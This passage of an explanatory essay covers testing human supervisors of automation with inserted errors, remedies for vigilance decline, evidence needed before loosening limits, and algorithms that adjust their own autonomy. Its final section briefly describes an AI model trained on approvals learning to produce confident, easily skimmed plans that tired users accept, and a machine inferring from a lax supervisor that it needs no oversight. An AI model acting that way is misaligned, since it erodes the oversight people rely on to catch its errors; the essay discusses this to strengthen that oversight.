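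Suppose a supervisor catches 16 of 20 inserted errors, or 80 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 per cent, so if the machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, the supervisor might miss anywhere from 3 to 22 of them. A test this small can't show that a good supervisor is good enough, though it can identify a very poor one. Catching 80 of 100 narrows the interval to between 71 and 87 per cent. To detect a fall from 80 to 60 per cent after a long quiet period, a tester needs about 80 inserted errors with the quiet period and another 80 without it.

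Testers also need a large sample to measure the rate of false overrides, since most outputs are correct. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3 per cent, a tester needs 99 correct outputs with no false overrides.

Counting false overrides also helps explain a fall in detection. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, measures a person's ability to tell errors from correct outputs as

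$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false-override rate}),$$

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a supervisor starts a shift with a catch rate of 80 per cent and a false-override rate of 10 per cent, and ends it with 60 and 3 per cent. In both cases *d*′ is about 2.1, so the supervisor can still recognise errors but has become more reluctant to act. Reminding them how harmful a missed error is might help. If *d*′ had fallen, they would more likely need rest. The calculation is less reliable if the supervisor stops looking for part of the shift, which Klein and Feltmate say is hard to distinguish from a mixture of reluctance and poorer discrimination.

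### Comparing the remedies

Breaks have the best experimental support. Besides Mackworth's results, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection and the slowing of responses. Such breaks take up about a tenth of the supervisor's time, during which someone else has to watch or the machine has to wait. These results come from single sessions, so they don't show that breaks prevent the complacency that builds up over months.

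Attention monitoring is easier to install but also easier to fool, as the Tesla drivers showed. A camera that follows the driver's eyes is harder to fool than a sensor in the steering wheel, though a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. NHTSA plans to test a monitor that also measures heart rate, vehicle handling and glances towards hazards, according to National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026). The 48 participants will each make four ten-minute drives, which is too little time to show how people behave once they are used to the system.

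An employer can monitor software reviewers through their records. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get quicker while approval rates stay the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure. A reviewer might leave each request open for 30 seconds without reading it.

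Practicing without the system does more to preserve people's skill than their attention. Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. In another experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues alternated ten minutes of automation with ten minutes of manual work and found no lasting loss when people took a task back. The result is encouraging, but ten minutes is too short for much skill to fade. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

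Better displays and controls can make a failure easier to notice and correct. Bainbridge warned that an automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to report unusual corrections. Some cars switch off their automation whenever the driver steers, which may discourage drivers from intervening. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners. Those whose cars let them steer without switching the system off were 40 to 48 per cent less likely to say that they would keep their hands off the wheel in worrying situations. The survey relied on drivers' own accounts, and the cars also differed in other ways.

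A second supervisor is expensive and may add little. If two people each catch 80 per cent of errors, together they miss 4 per cent if their misses are independent, but 20 per cent if they miss the same errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so an organisation should test the pair together before relying on the 4 per cent figure.

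### When to remove the person or the automation

If the supervisor still fails the test after these changes, the organisation should consider dividing the work differently. Bainbridge's advice depends on how fast the failure develops and how easily the machine can stop. The machine should shut itself down if stopping is simple and inexpensive. A failure that does its damage within seconds requires a reliable automatic response. She concluded that the plant should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A person can take over a process that will stay stable for several minutes while they work out what is wrong.

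People can still oversee a machine when they no longer take part in its individual decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which people study the machine's results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign it. They can look for patterns across thousands of decisions, but they can't undo harm that has already happened.

Removing the automation makes more sense when the person has to do the whole task anyway to check it. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which performance was worse with computer assistance, because operators made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's too. Young and Stanton's cliff-edge principle would also favour manual control here, at least until the machine no longer needs a human fallback.

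### Evidence for loosening a limit

Suppose the hospital wants to raise its cart's speed cap from 6 to 8 km/h because it thinks that the cart can now avoid people without the porter's help. It should first write down what counts as a failure, how many trips it will observe, and what result would justify the change. If the cart fails with probability *p* on each trip, the chance of *n* trips without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, the hospital needs

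$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that means about 3,000 trips without a failure. If one failure occurs, the hospital needs about 4,740 trips in total to support the same claim.

The team has to fix the number in advance because a team that keeps repeating the test can pass by luck. A cart that fails on average once in 1,000 trips has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 without failing. If the team discards each failed series and starts again, the chance of at least one success in ten series is 40 per cent.

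The result applies only to the conditions of the trial. If 30 of the 3,000 trips were on wet floors, they show only that the failure rate on wet floors is probably below 10 per cent. Trips at 6 km/h are weak evidence of safety at 8 km/h, so the hospital has to test the higher speed in a closed corridor or with a safety driver. If the trial relies on a porter to report failures and the porter notices only 80 per cent of them, 3,000 trips with no reported failures count as 2,400, which supports a failure rate below 1 in 800.

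The hospital should then loosen one limit at a time. If it raised the speed and admitted the cart to the children's ward in the same week, it wouldn't know which change had caused any new near misses. UN regulators tied their higher speed cap for automated cars to specific abilities, such as changing lanes while stopping. The hospital should decide beforehand which events would make it return to the old limit, and keep enough trained porters to do so. It should also retest the porters, who will have less to do if the cart needs help less often.

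A software update can introduce new failures, so the trip count should normally restart after each one. At 50 trips a day, 3,000 trips take 60 days, and a cart that receives an update every month would never finish. Its owner can update less often, run many carts at once, or show that a particular change can't affect the behaviour under test. Replaying recorded trips can reveal new faults quickly, but it covers only situations the cart has already encountered.

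Rarer harms require far more evidence. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million trials takes three million trials without a failure. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said in July 2026 that automated vehicles had covered only a fraction of the miles that people drive, and that it could take several more years to gather enough data to compare the two (WTOP's *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026)).

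### Systems that adjust their own autonomy

Instead of waiting for the owner to loosen each limit, a machine can learn from its supervisor's responses how much autonomy to take. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, propose an algorithm with four levels. At level 0 a person does the task. At level 1 the machine needs prior approval, at level 2 it acts while a person watches, and at level 3 it acts alone. The algorithm works as follows:

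1. The owner sets which levels the machine may use for each action in each situation.
2. The machine estimates how likely the supervisor is to approve, refuse or override the action at each level.
3. It chooses the combination of actions and levels with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of the supervisor's time.
4. It records the supervisor's response and updates its estimates.
5. Occasionally it considers a neighbouring level, favouring those that it expects to cost less. If the owner's rules forbid that level, it must ask a person for permission to try it.

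Basich and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated delivery robot that had to cross roads and open doors. At first, the robot needed approval or manual help at every obstacle. The table shows how it handled its actions as it repeated one delivery.

| Share of actions | At the start | After 25 deliveries | After 100 | After 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Done by a person | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
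| With prior approval | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

After 150 deliveries, the system was choosing the least demanding suitable level in nearly all the situations it could still meet, and had needed about 275 responses from the simulated supervisor. With random deliveries, it needed about 375. A simulated car that had to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle chose that level in almost 90 per cent of situations with fewer than 60 responses.

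These scores measure how well the machine learned what its supervisor would accept, not how safe it is, because the algorithm defines competence by the supervisor's responses. Basich and colleagues say this, and they assume a supervisor who answers consistently and whose standards eventually settle. They also describe a robot that can push doors open but not pull them. If the robot can't tell push doors from pull doors, its supervisor's correct answers look random to it. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2020) addresses this problem by using the responses to find features missing from the robot's model.

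A supervisor who approves everything is a more serious problem, because the machine receives the same responses that a perfect machine would receive from a careful supervisor. Suppose one action in 100 is harmful and the supervisor stops 17 per cent of those. The machine will estimate that about one action in 590 is unacceptable, and may infer that it no longer needs supervision. Asking permission to try a higher level does not help if the same inattentive person grants it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related danger in which an AI model trained on users' approvals learns to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired users accept.

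The owner can reduce the danger by testing the supervisor with inserted errors and using the results to correct the machine's estimates. If the supervisor catches 17 per cent of the inserted errors, and these are as hard to spot as real ones, dividing the rate of justified overrides by 0.17 gives a better estimate of how often the machine is wrong. The owner can also have someone other than the daily supervisor grant each new level, based on a separate trial. For actions that could do irreversible harm, the rules in step 1 can require prior approval permanently, regardless of how many past actions were approved.
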